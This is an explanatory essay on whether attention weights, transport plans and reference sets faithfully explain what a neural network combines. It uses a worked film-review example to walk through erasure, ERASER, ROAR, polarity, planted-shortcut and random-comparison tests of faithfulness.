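# Attention weights, transport plans and reference sets as explanations of what a neural network combines

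## What a pooling or attention layer combines, and what it means to explain it

Neural networks compute with vectors (lists of numbers), and many kinds of data enter a network as a set of vectors whose number varies between inputs. A sentence becomes one vector per token (a word or a fragment of a word), a protein one vector per amino acid, and an image one vector per patch. The last part of the network, which produces the prediction, usually requires a single vector of fixed length. A layer in between therefore has to combine the many vectors into one, a step called aggregation or pooling. The simplest such layer takes the average. Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer networks used in current language models, takes a weighted average, with weights computed separately for each input.

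Attention weights are easy to plot over a text or an image, and many researchers have used them to explain what a network did. Others have objected that a large weight need not mean a large influence. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) traces the debate back to 2019. Part of the disagreement arises because the question "What did the model combine?" can mean several things, and a list of weights fully answers only one of them.

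### Why a network has to aggregate

*Aggregating residue-level protein language model embeddings with optimal transport* (NaderiAlizadeh and Singh, 2025) describes the problem for proteins. A protein language model, a network trained on very large collections of amino-acid sequences, turns a protein of n amino acids into n vectors of d numbers each. But a biologist may want to know something about the whole protein, such as whether it is a kinase or at what temperature it melts. An ordinary classifier takes a fixed number of inputs, while proteins vary in length. In the protein-fold benchmark used in *A Trainable Optimal Transport Embedding for Feature Aggregation* (Mialon, Chen and colleagues, 2020), sequences range from tens to thousands of amino acids.

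When the data have no natural order, the result must also stay the same if the elements are shuffled. This property is called permutation invariance, and sums, averages and maxima all have it. *Rep the Set* (Skianis, Nikolentzos and colleagues, 2019) requires it because it represents a document as a set of word vectors and a graph as a set of node vectors. Order matters in proteins and sentences, but NaderiAlizadeh and Singh accept permutation invariance there because they assume the language model has already encoded the relevant information about order in each vector.

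Mean pooling of the vectors x₁, …, xₙ is simply

z = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Average pooling gives every vector a weight of 1/n, which NaderiAlizadeh and Singh consider unrealistic. A protein's function may depend on a few amino acids at its active site, but in a protein of 1,000 amino acids, ten of them make up only one per cent of the average. Max pooling, a common alternative, keeps the largest value in each coordinate and discards the rest. Neither rule has trainable parameters. *Set Transformer* (2018) illustrates this drawback with an extreme example, the task of reporting the largest number in a set. One element determines the answer, so a layer that can give that element most of the weight has an advantage over an average.

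### Attention pooling and self-attention

Attention pooling replaces the equal shares with computed ones. In its plainest form the layer has one learned query q, a vector of the same length as the inputs. The dot product of q with an input (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add up) gives that input a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer adds up the weighted inputs:

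sᵢ = q · xᵢ

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

z = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. If all the scores are equal, each weight is 1/n and the layer does mean pooling. Training adjusts q along with the rest of the network. After training, q is the same for every input, but the weights still vary because the scores depend on the x's. Because the weights sum to 1, one x can gain weight only if others lose it.

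Researchers use this layer to find out what a language model represents internally. They train small classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations, which are the vectors it computes for each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe with one trained query, a softmax and a linear classifier applied to the weighted average. In computer vision, *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) lists similar layers in image retrieval, models that connect images and text, and multiple instance learning.

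In multiple instance learning, attention pooling is also meant to serve as an explanation. The training data are bags of instances, and only the bags have labels. For example, a tissue slide marked malignant is a bag, and the patches cut from it are its instances. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) pooled the instance vectors hₖ with softmax weights and computed the scores with a small network, wᵀ tanh(V hₖ). They argued that in a positive bag the high weights should fall on the "key instances" that trigger the label. On 100 images of colon tissue, their model reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, against 86.0 for the same design with mean pooling, and an example heat map of the weights largely matched the patches that contained the relevant cells. This match is encouraging for a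 pathologist who wants to know where to look, but it only compares the weights with the true labels of the patches, so it does not establish that the network's answer relied on those patches.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes attention more generally, with three roles for vectors. In self-attention, learned matrices turn each input xᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The query of position i, compared with the key of position j, yields the weight, and the weight multiplies the value vector of position j:

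αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of coordinates in a query, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. In language models that generate text, the sums run only over positions up to i. Self-attention uses a different query for each of its n inputs, so it produces n outputs, each a weighted sum. To classify a whole text or image, a network may use the output at one special position or pool the outputs again. A transformer layer also runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side and adds up their results.

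For explanation, the important feature of this design is the split between keys and values. An input's key helps determine its weight, which then multiplies the input's value vector. Separate learned matrices produce the key and the value, so we can't infer the value vector's length or direction from the weight alone. In the plain pooling layer above, each input serves as its own value vector, so the separation is less complete, but the weight is still a single number that multiplies a whole vector.

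### A small example, and three questions about it

Suppose a layer has a single query and three inputs, A, B and C, with scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10, so the attention weights are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Input | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| B | 0.3 | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.3) |
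| C | 0.1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.8, 0.3) |

The layer's output is (0.8, 0.3). In this example, the model scores film reviews, with higher scores for more favourable reviews. The score is the output's first coordinate, 0.8. Mean pooling of the same value vectors would have given (0.5, 0.33) and a score of 0.5.

Someone who asks what the model combined here might want to know which weights the layer applied. They are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the largest on A. This answer is correct by definition, so no experiment could overturn it.

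The person might instead want to know how much each input supplied to the layer's output. The last column of the table shows this, and B ranks first. It supplies 0.6 of the first coordinate, twice as much as A, although it has half of A's weight. C's contribution has the opposite sign. Cunningham and Cirone (2026) point out in *Contribution Weights* that a term's effect on a weighted sum of vectors depends on its weight, the vector's length and its direction relative to the others. B also supplies the whole of the second coordinate, so even in this small example, anyone who wants a single number per input has to decide whether that counts.

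The question may instead be which inputs the final prediction depends on. This concerns how the whole network's output would change if something were different. B's second coordinate has no effect on the model's score, so it can be ignored here. An input affects that score through both its value vector and its weight, and changing one weight changes the others. For a small change in the attention score sᵢ, the model's score changes at the rate aᵢ(vᵢ − 0.8), where vᵢ is the first coordinate of the value vector. This rate is −0.18 for A, 0.36 for B and −0.18 for C. A slightly better match between A and the query would therefore lower the model's score, even though A has the largest weight and a positive value. Most of the weight A gained would come from B, whose value is far higher.

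In a real network, the vectors that enter the layer are often mixtures already. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that in language models, the activation at one token contains information from the tokens before it. A weight on the seventh position therefore applies to a vector that may contain a good deal of information from the other six words. Later layers then transform the output further. For these reasons, researchers who want to know how a network's output depends on its inputs usually intervene, for instance with erasure tests, which remove inputs and measure how the output changes.

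Anyone can read the attention weights, so the dispute over attention is about how much each input supplies and how much the prediction depends on it. Both are easily confused with the weights. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the rest. In the example, that would make A twice as important as B, which is wrong for both the amounts supplied and the sensitivities just computed. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, suggest that this reading was so attractive because earlier recurrent networks offered only opaque internal states, whereas attention came with explicit maps from token to token that resembled the way people read. They add that the assumption that heavily weighted tokens must matter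 for the decision was rarely stated.

### Faithful, plausible and clear

The film review also shows how a wrong explanation can be convincing. Suppose that A is the word "superb", B a comma and C the word "dull". The comma contributes twice as much to the score as "superb" does, but a heat map of the weights would show "superb" brightest, and most readers would find that plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out two terms that most later work uses. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces sensible-sounding reasons for another model's decisions, with no guarantee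 that those reasons are faithful. They also describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, cite work on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

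An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights misrepresented what the model had relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue against using human judgement to test faithfulness, since people who could tell by inspection how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

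In the running example, the weights are an exact record of what the layer multiplied by what, but they put A and B in the wrong order as a ranking of what pushed the score up. Whether they are faithful therefore depends on what they are used to explain. Calling a layer "inherently interpretable" because its explanation is part of its computation doesn't settle whether that explanation is faithful for a given use. Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a claim to be tested by the same methods as explanations computed after training, and they give attention as an example of a mechanism that was considered inherently interpretable before anyone checked.

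Researchers have since looked to other layers for similar explanations. These layers match the inputs to a reference set, which is a fixed number of learned vectors. They often do this with a transport plan, which lists how much of each input goes to each reference vector. Because all inputs share the same references, a person could study these once and then read every new case as a pattern of matches. Skianis and colleagues called their model "highly interpretable" after finding that its reference vectors lay close to words such as "striker" and "rugby", and NaderiAlizadeh and Singh hoped that learned references would serve as archetypes for a task.

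Being able to name a reference vector helps readers follow an explanation. This clarity is separate from both faithfulness and plausibility. A print-out of every multiplication in a network would be perfectly faithful, but readers could not follow it. Bibal and colleagues note that, without some demand for transparency to the user, the most faithful explanation would be the black-box model itself. What counts as clear also depends on the audience, which Lyu and colleagues say may be the model's developers, other researchers or the people who use it. A clear explanation can still be false, and studies with people are needed to find out whether they understand these explanations.

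Faithfulness comes in degrees. Much of the early work treated it as a yes-or-no property and used counterexamples to refute one method after another. Jacovi and Goldberg regard this as unproductive because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always differ from the model on some input. The argument is a little hasty, since an account can leave things out without being wrong about what it includes, but the practical conclusion is sound. The weights in the example misrank A and B but correctly place C last, since its contribution is the smallest. Simply calling the weights "unfaithful" would ignore what they get right. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking for which models and tasks a method is faithful enough to use, perhaps for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, and for which regions of the input, down to single cases.

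They left open how to measure such degrees, and four years later Lyu and colleagues still found no agreed measure. Authors typically relied on one test, sometimes with doubtful assumptions, and the results of different studies often could not be reconciled.

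## How faithfulness is tested and where the tests mislead

Most tests of faithfulness are erasure tests, and their results can depend on how the experimenter removes the inputs. This happens even in the small film review example above, where A, B and C have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.5, 2 and −1, giving a score of 0.8.

### Deleting one input

Suppose an experimenter deletes A and leaves the other two weights unchanged. The score falls to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, a drop of 0.3. But the remaining weights now sum to only 0.4, and softmax weights always sum to 1. If the experimenter rescales them to 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, the score becomes 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, a rise of 0.45. Whether A appears to raise or lower the rating therefore depends on whether the experimenter rescales the remaining weights.

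Both calculations are correct. Leaving the weights alone subtracts what A supplied to the layer's output. Rescaling gives the score the layer would have computed without A, since softmax would then have divided all the weight between B and C. In general, deleting an input with weight aᵢ and value vᵢ from a layer with score s, and rescaling, lowers the score by

aᵢ(vᵢ − s) / (1 − aᵢ)

This is −0.45 for A, 0.51 for B and −0.2 for C. The numerator is the sensitivity calculated in the opening section, so these values have the same signs as the sensitivities.

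An experimenter might also keep A's place but fill it with zeros. In a layer without bias terms, A's attention score and value both become 0. The exponentials are then 1, 3 and 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so A still receives a fifth of the attention despite being "deleted", and the film score is 1.0.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) rescaled the remaining weights because the vector for the whole document would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way the network never met in training. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey importance scores in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and argue that each method assumes something about what it means for a feature to be absent, and that authors should report this assumption. The sign for A depends on that assumption.

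### Removing what an explanation ranks highest

The most widely used scores come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that classify text and point to the passages behind their answers. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and r the set of tokens that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

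A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, since removing the tokens it selects should make the model less confident. Its sufficiency score should be low, which is easy to misread because a low score means the selected tokens are enough. A negative score on either measure means the model became more confident after the removal.

Attention gives every token a graded weight, so a test needs a rule for how many tokens count as selected. *ERASER* uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and averages the results, a summary called the area over the perturbation curve. It also reports scores for a random ranking, a baseline needed to interpret the others. On film reviews, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.129, compared with 0.058 for the random ranking. On articles about clinical trials, attention scored −0.002 and the random ranking scored −0.001.

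If we use the film score instead of a probability and rescale the weights in the running example, an explanation that selects only A has a comprehensiveness of −0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.3. An explanation that selects only B has a comprehensiveness of 0.51 and a sufficiency of −1.2, so B is better on both measures. The two measures can also disagree. If a review contains "superb" and "delightful", and either word is enough for a confident prediction, an explanation that selects only "superb" has an excellent sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness near zero.

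Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The same holds between each of them and infidelity, a score for explanations that give each feature a number. With φ for those numbers, I for a random change to the input and s for the model's score,

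infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Infidelity is low if the numbers correctly predict how far each change moves the score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are not measurement errors. A highlighted word might mean that the prediction depends on it or that it alone would support the prediction, and readers can't tell which from the highlighting. Whoever chooses the test must therefore also choose which claim to test. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a bank that must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. The law and the purpose of the notice settle some of these choices and leave others open.

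*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency for current language models, citing the little compute they take and an earlier comparison that favoured them over four other measures. Newer variants blur or weaken tokens in proportion to their importance instead of deleting them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this can penalise a method unfairly, because methods with differently shaped scores remove different amounts of information. It corrects for the expected loss. The problem matters for attention, which often puts most of its weight on a few tokens, while gradients spread importance more widely.

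Serrano and Smith used a more tangible measure, the number of removals needed to change the model's decision. They zeroed attention weights from largest to smallest, rescaled the rest each time, and stopped when the predicted class changed. Suppose the film model calls a review favourable when its score is above 0.5. Following the attention ranking, we remove A first, which leaves the score at 1.25, so the decision flips only after we remove B too. Removing B alone lowers the score to 0.29 and flips the decision, so following the attention ranking takes one more removal than necessary.

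Finding the smallest set that flips a decision would require trying every subset, which is impractical for a long text. Serrano and Smith instead compared attention with a random ranking, a ranking by gradient (how fast the decision score changes with each weight) and a ranking by gradient times weight. Ranking by gradient often flipped the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention. A ranking that needs more removals than another is clearly not the most concise account of the decision, but the one that needs the fewest may still be far from the best, since nobody knows the smallest set. The test also removes vectors at the attention layer, which already mix information from several words, so its results may not apply to the individual words at those positions.

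None of these measures examines whether an input pushes for or against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, proposed a check of this polarity. They take the input x* with the largest explanation weight w(x*), ignoring sign, and remove it:

ΔC = m(x) − m(x without x*)

The explanation fails if w(x*) and ΔC have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so attention fails whenever removing the top input makes the model more confident. This happened in 31 per cent of cases on Yelp reviews, 28 per cent on news topics and 40 per cent on questions about images. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient, the failure rate fell to between 2 and 6 per cent. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness hardly differed between explanations that passed and those that failed, probably because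 they average over many inputs and so hide an error in the top one.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the missing minus sign, but their results suggest another cause as well. When they used only the size of the gradient, which leaves every score positive, the failure rate on Yelp still fell from 31 to 15 per cent. Such scores cannot mark an input as negative, so the improvement must have come from ranking a different input first. A single test result can also depend on how the test is run. In the running example, attention fails the polarity check on A if the experimenter rescales the weights and passes otherwise. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing tokens, which reduces the effect of such conflicts but does not resolve them.

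### Comparing the weights with other measures, or replacing them

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with two standard measures of importance. One is leave-one-out: delete each word in turn and record how far the class probabilities move. The other is the gradient of the output with respect to each word, which they computed while holding the attention weights fixed. For each text they then measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ:

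τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ runs from −1 to 1. In the film review, deletion with rescaling changes the score by 0.45 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.2 for C, ignoring signs. Attention ranks A above B, the reverse of the deletion order, but agrees with deletion on the other two pairs, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Ignoring signs also hides that the score rises when A is deleted.

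Jain and Wallace found mostly weak agreement in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They warned that neither measure is a ground truth, and that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose arbitrary ranking adds noise to τ. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that neither agreement nor disagreement is evidence about faithfulness, because the measures used for comparison may be unfaithful themselves. That seems too strong for leave-one-out, which measures how the model's output changes when a word is missing. A low τ shows that the weights predict this change poorly. A high τ shows less, since two rankings can be wrong in the same way.

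Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, leaving the word vectors unchanged, and took the median change in the output. Shuffling the film review's weights changes the score by between 0.15 and 1.05, with a median of 0.6, so this score does depend on where the weights fall. In a more demanding test, they searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while leaving the output almost unchanged (within 0.01 for text classification). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to 0.69 for sets with no overlap.

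Such alternatives are easy to find by hand in the example. Weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 also give 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, with no weight on A (softmax can get arbitrarily close to 0). The divergence from the original weights is 0.28. With n inputs and one score to reproduce, the weights can generally move in n − 2 independent directions without changing the score, so alternatives exist for almost any text longer than two words. Their existence shows that the score alone does not determine the heat map, but it reveals little about which inputs the model relied on with the weights it actually computed. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) similarly objects that the search detaches the weights from the parameters that produce them, so the trained model might never assign the alternative weights to any input.

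### Inputs unlike the training data

A related objection to deletion tests is that they use inputs unlike any in the network's training data, such as a review with a fifth of its words missing or a photograph with grey squares over the important parts. The output may change because the input is unusual, regardless of what information was removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs degraded in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The degraded photographs therefore still held most of the useful information, and the original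 network failed because it had not been trained on such pictures. A deletion test on that network could give a poor ranking of the pixels a good score merely because the altered pictures cause errors.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, answer that the cause is unambiguous for a particular trained model. The experimenter replaced some features, and this changed the prediction. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model. They still object to unfamiliar inputs because readers expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned. Suppose a model learns to rate single words, and an experimenter "removes" the word by replacing it with a mask token. The training data contain no mask tokens, so the model's response to one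 depends largely on its random starting values and other settings. Every importance score for that model then includes an arbitrary number.

This version of the objection is more convincing because it explains why an accurate measurement can still mislead. It also suggests that some replacements for removed tokens are better than others. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the resulting text was to the model. Accuracy fell least when they used mask tokens or blocked attention to the removed positions. With BERT, a transformer for classifying text, on short film reviews, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens did. The choice of replacement also affects which explanation method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work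 in which the ranking of six methods changed with the replacement value.

A more thorough remedy is to train models on incomplete inputs as well as complete ones. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text with most of its tokens removed at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the models became much better at handling incomplete ones. The faithfulness scores also changed a good deal. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a network's responses to altered copies of an input, had a comprehensiveness of 52.0 points with ordinary models and 36.3 with the specially trained ones on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Hase and colleagues explain that deletions that drive a model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the resulting inputs are unfamiliar. Some of the high scores in the literature may therefore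 be high because the models were not trained on incomplete inputs.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, likewise included masked tokens in training, then tested nine importance measures. The measures that work by masking became consistently more faithful. This approach makes sense for someone about to train a model, but it can't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use, because the retrained version is a different model.

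### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They ranked the pixels in every training and test image by estimated importance, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than when pixels are removed at random. Gradients and two related methods did no better than random removal, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better.

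If accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably contained information the original network could use. If accuracy holds up, either the pixels were useless or others contained the same information. For the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful explanation might give all the credit to "great". When "great" is removed, a newly trained model learns to use "liked", so accuracy stays high and the explanation seems to have failed.

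Madsen, Meade and colleagues deal with this in Recursive ROAR. They mask a tenth of the tokens, retrain, recompute the importance scores with the new model, mask another tenth, and so on. Once "great" has gone, a faithful measure should pick out "liked" in the next round. They summarise the outcome as

RACU = area between the random curve and the explanation's curve / area between the random curve and the fully masked level

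where the curves plot the model's performance against the share of masked tokens. A score of 0 means no better than random removal, and a negative score means worse. In recurrent networks, attention ranged from 7.6 per cent on hospital records of anaemia to 77.7 per cent on a synthetic story task. It did better than the gradient-based methods on some tasks and worse on others, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about the next.

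Retraining also causes problems. Madsen and colleagues compute importance for the correct label, so the removal can reveal the label. If they mask "bad" only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive. This makes an importance measure look less faithful than it is. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found the opposite error for images. They altered importance maps in ways that could not add information about the network, and the ROAR scores often improved. Blurry maps tended to do well, so a good ROAR score may partly reflect smoothness. Both versions of ROAR also discard the model being explained. Their results describe how well a method works for an architecture on a task, which may help someone choose a method but does not show whether any single heat map is faithful.

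### Planting the evidence

All the tests so far lack a known right answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to create one. The experimenter picks a token that will determine the label, inserts it into copies of real texts, relabels them accordingly, and trains a model on the original and altered texts together. This model should do about as well on ordinary texts as a second model trained only on the original data. To check that the first model uses the token, the experimenter measures its accuracy on texts where only the token predicts the label. If it passes this check, a faithful explanation should rank the token at the top.

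Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider this the most valid alternative to their own test. Its strength is that researchers check the model's behaviour instead of guessing what it relies on. They add that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted token than on texts without one. An explanation method that finds a single decisive token may still fail on an ordinary review, where the evidence is several mild phrases and a negation.

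### Comparison with chance under two kinds of removal

Another reply to the unnatural-input objection is to accept that the altered inputs are strange and to compare them with inputs that are equally strange. If the experimenter removes random tokens in the same way and in the same number, any damage from strangeness alone should affect both. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn this into a statistical test. They keep the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much of the prediction survives:

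NSR = (score with only the selected tokens − score with an empty input) / (score with the full input − score with an empty input)

In one example of normalised score retention (NSR), a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. It gives 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are left, and 0.50 when no words are left. NSR divides the first rise above 0.50 that the two words produce (0.22) by the rise that the full text produces (0.28), which gives 0.79. The calculation is repeated for 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of these that the explanation beats, so a random ranking would achieve 50 per cent.

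The tests remove the unselected tokens in two ways. Deletion cuts them out. Retrieval infill replaces them with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that would give away a label, so the selected tokens must still support the prediction when surrounded by other words.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. The deletion and infill tests conflicted most for attention in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Attention won 86.4 per cent of comparisons under deletion and 42.6 per cent under infill, so the explanation would have seemed faithful under deletion alone but worse than chance under infill alone. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention won 77.3 per cent under deletion and 77.5 per cent under infill. On full-length film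 reviews, infill usually gave the higher figure, for instance 91.8 against 71.3 per cent for Llama 3.2. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four fifths of a long review leaves a badly damaged text.

The 44-point gap is an outlier. For attention, the median gap across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task was only 1.7 points. So the kind of removal often matters little, but a researcher who tries only one kind cannot tell whether their case is an exception.

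Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had win rates below 50 per cent. Fourteen of these involved gradients, which sometimes selected an opening "a" but not the adjectives. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", though a few, at 49.4 or 49.6 per cent, are practically at chance. Win rates also varied with the prompt and the share of tokens retained. Rewording the prompt raised the win rate of gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI from 14.7 to 68.6 per cent. For GPT-2 on German text, the win rate of attention rose from 47.2 to 66.6 per cent as the share of retained tokens grew from a tenth to a half.

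Results were weaker for BERT. Basu and Chakraborty report that the tokens selected by attention beat random ones by a statistically significant margin in 33.2 per cent of long film reviews and in none of the examples from four other datasets.

Random comparisons clearly improve on raw scores, since they expose poor explanations that would otherwise look respectable, but they don't resolve the objection about unnatural inputs. Basu and Chakraborty write that the comparison cancels the effects of strangeness, but this holds only if the strangeness harms selected and random tokens equally. The model may handle the fragment "gorgeous seductive" more easily than "a movie". Infill can also mislead, because a few original words scattered among passages from other texts hardly make a natural sentence, and the new passages may contain evidence of their own. When the two kinds of removal agree, as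 they do for Qwen, it is harder to attribute the result to either one. NSR also measures a form of sufficiency, so even a high win rate doesn't show whether the model would have done just as well without the selected tokens.

The table sets these tests against the three questions from the opening section.

| Procedure | Weights applied | Amount supplied | Dependence of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
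| Reading off the weights | Exact | No | No |
| Deletion at the layer, other weights left alone | No | Yes, in the direction of the score | Only if the other weights would really stay fixed |
| Deletion at the layer, weights rescaled | No | No | Yes, on the vectors entering the layer |
| Correlation with gradients or leave-one-out | No | Partly, if the gradient holds the weights fixed | Only as well as the other measure captures it |
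| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | No | No | For a group of inputs and one kind of removal |
| Removals until the decision flips | No | No | For the decision, relative to other rankings |
| Shuffling or replacing the weights | No | No | On the weights, without showing which inputs matter |
| ROAR and Recursive ROAR | No | No | For newly trained models of the same design |
| Polarity check | No | No | Direction only, for the top-ranked input |
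| Planted evidence | No | No | For the planted token |
| ICE | No | No | Whether the selected tokens preserve the prediction better than random ones |

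## Whether attention weights must be unique and match measured importance

Several of these tests come from a dispute that began in 2019 with Jain and Wallace. Their argument against attention as an explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. A faithful explanation should agree with other measures of how important each word is.
2. Very different attention weights should produce a different prediction. If they don't, the other heat map explains the prediction just as well.
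3. In recurrent classifiers, attention weights often fail on both counts.
4. Researchers should therefore not present a heat map of the weights as the reason for a prediction.

The measurements have held up. Bibal and colleagues describe a later study that shuffled the attention weights of similar networks on several kinds of task and again found that the output changed little. Most of the disagreement is about whether a faithful explanation must agree with other measures of importance, and whether it must be the only one that fits the prediction.

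### What Jain and Wallace measured

Their main model was a bidirectional recurrent network, which processes a text in both directions, so the vector at each position may contain information from any word. A single attention layer then pools these vectors. For comparison, they trained a simple encoder that computes each vector from one word alone. The tasks included judging sentiment in sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB), sorting newsgroup posts, recognising diagnoses in hospital records, answering questions about CNN news articles and short artificial stories (bAbI), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

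The table gives the average Kendall's τ between the attention weights and two other measures of importance. Where an entry is a range, it covers the different classes of a task.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, simple encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
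| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Agreement with leave-one-out also improved with the simple encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the probability at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. In many texts across the datasets, one word had a large weight, yet shuffling barely changed the model's output. The search for alternative weights often found ones whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69.

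Hospital records that the model classed as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed these predictions substantially, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved them. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words reveal the diagnosis, so the prediction fails when the attention layer gives those words too little weight.

### Must the weights agree with gradients and deletion?

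Jain and Wallace blamed the recurrent encoder for the poor agreement, and a little algebra supports them. Let s be the model's score, xᵢ the i-th word and vⱼ the value at position j. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient for word i is

∂s/∂xᵢ = a₁ ∂v₁/∂xᵢ + … + aₙ ∂vₙ/∂xᵢ

In the simple encoder, word i affects only the value at its own position, so the gradient reduces to the single term aᵢ ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ, which has the attention weight as a factor. The weight is also a factor in the formula for deletion with rescaling, aᵢ(vᵢ − s)/(1 − aᵢ). Some of the good agreement between attention weights and measured importance in simple encoders therefore follows from the formulas themselves.

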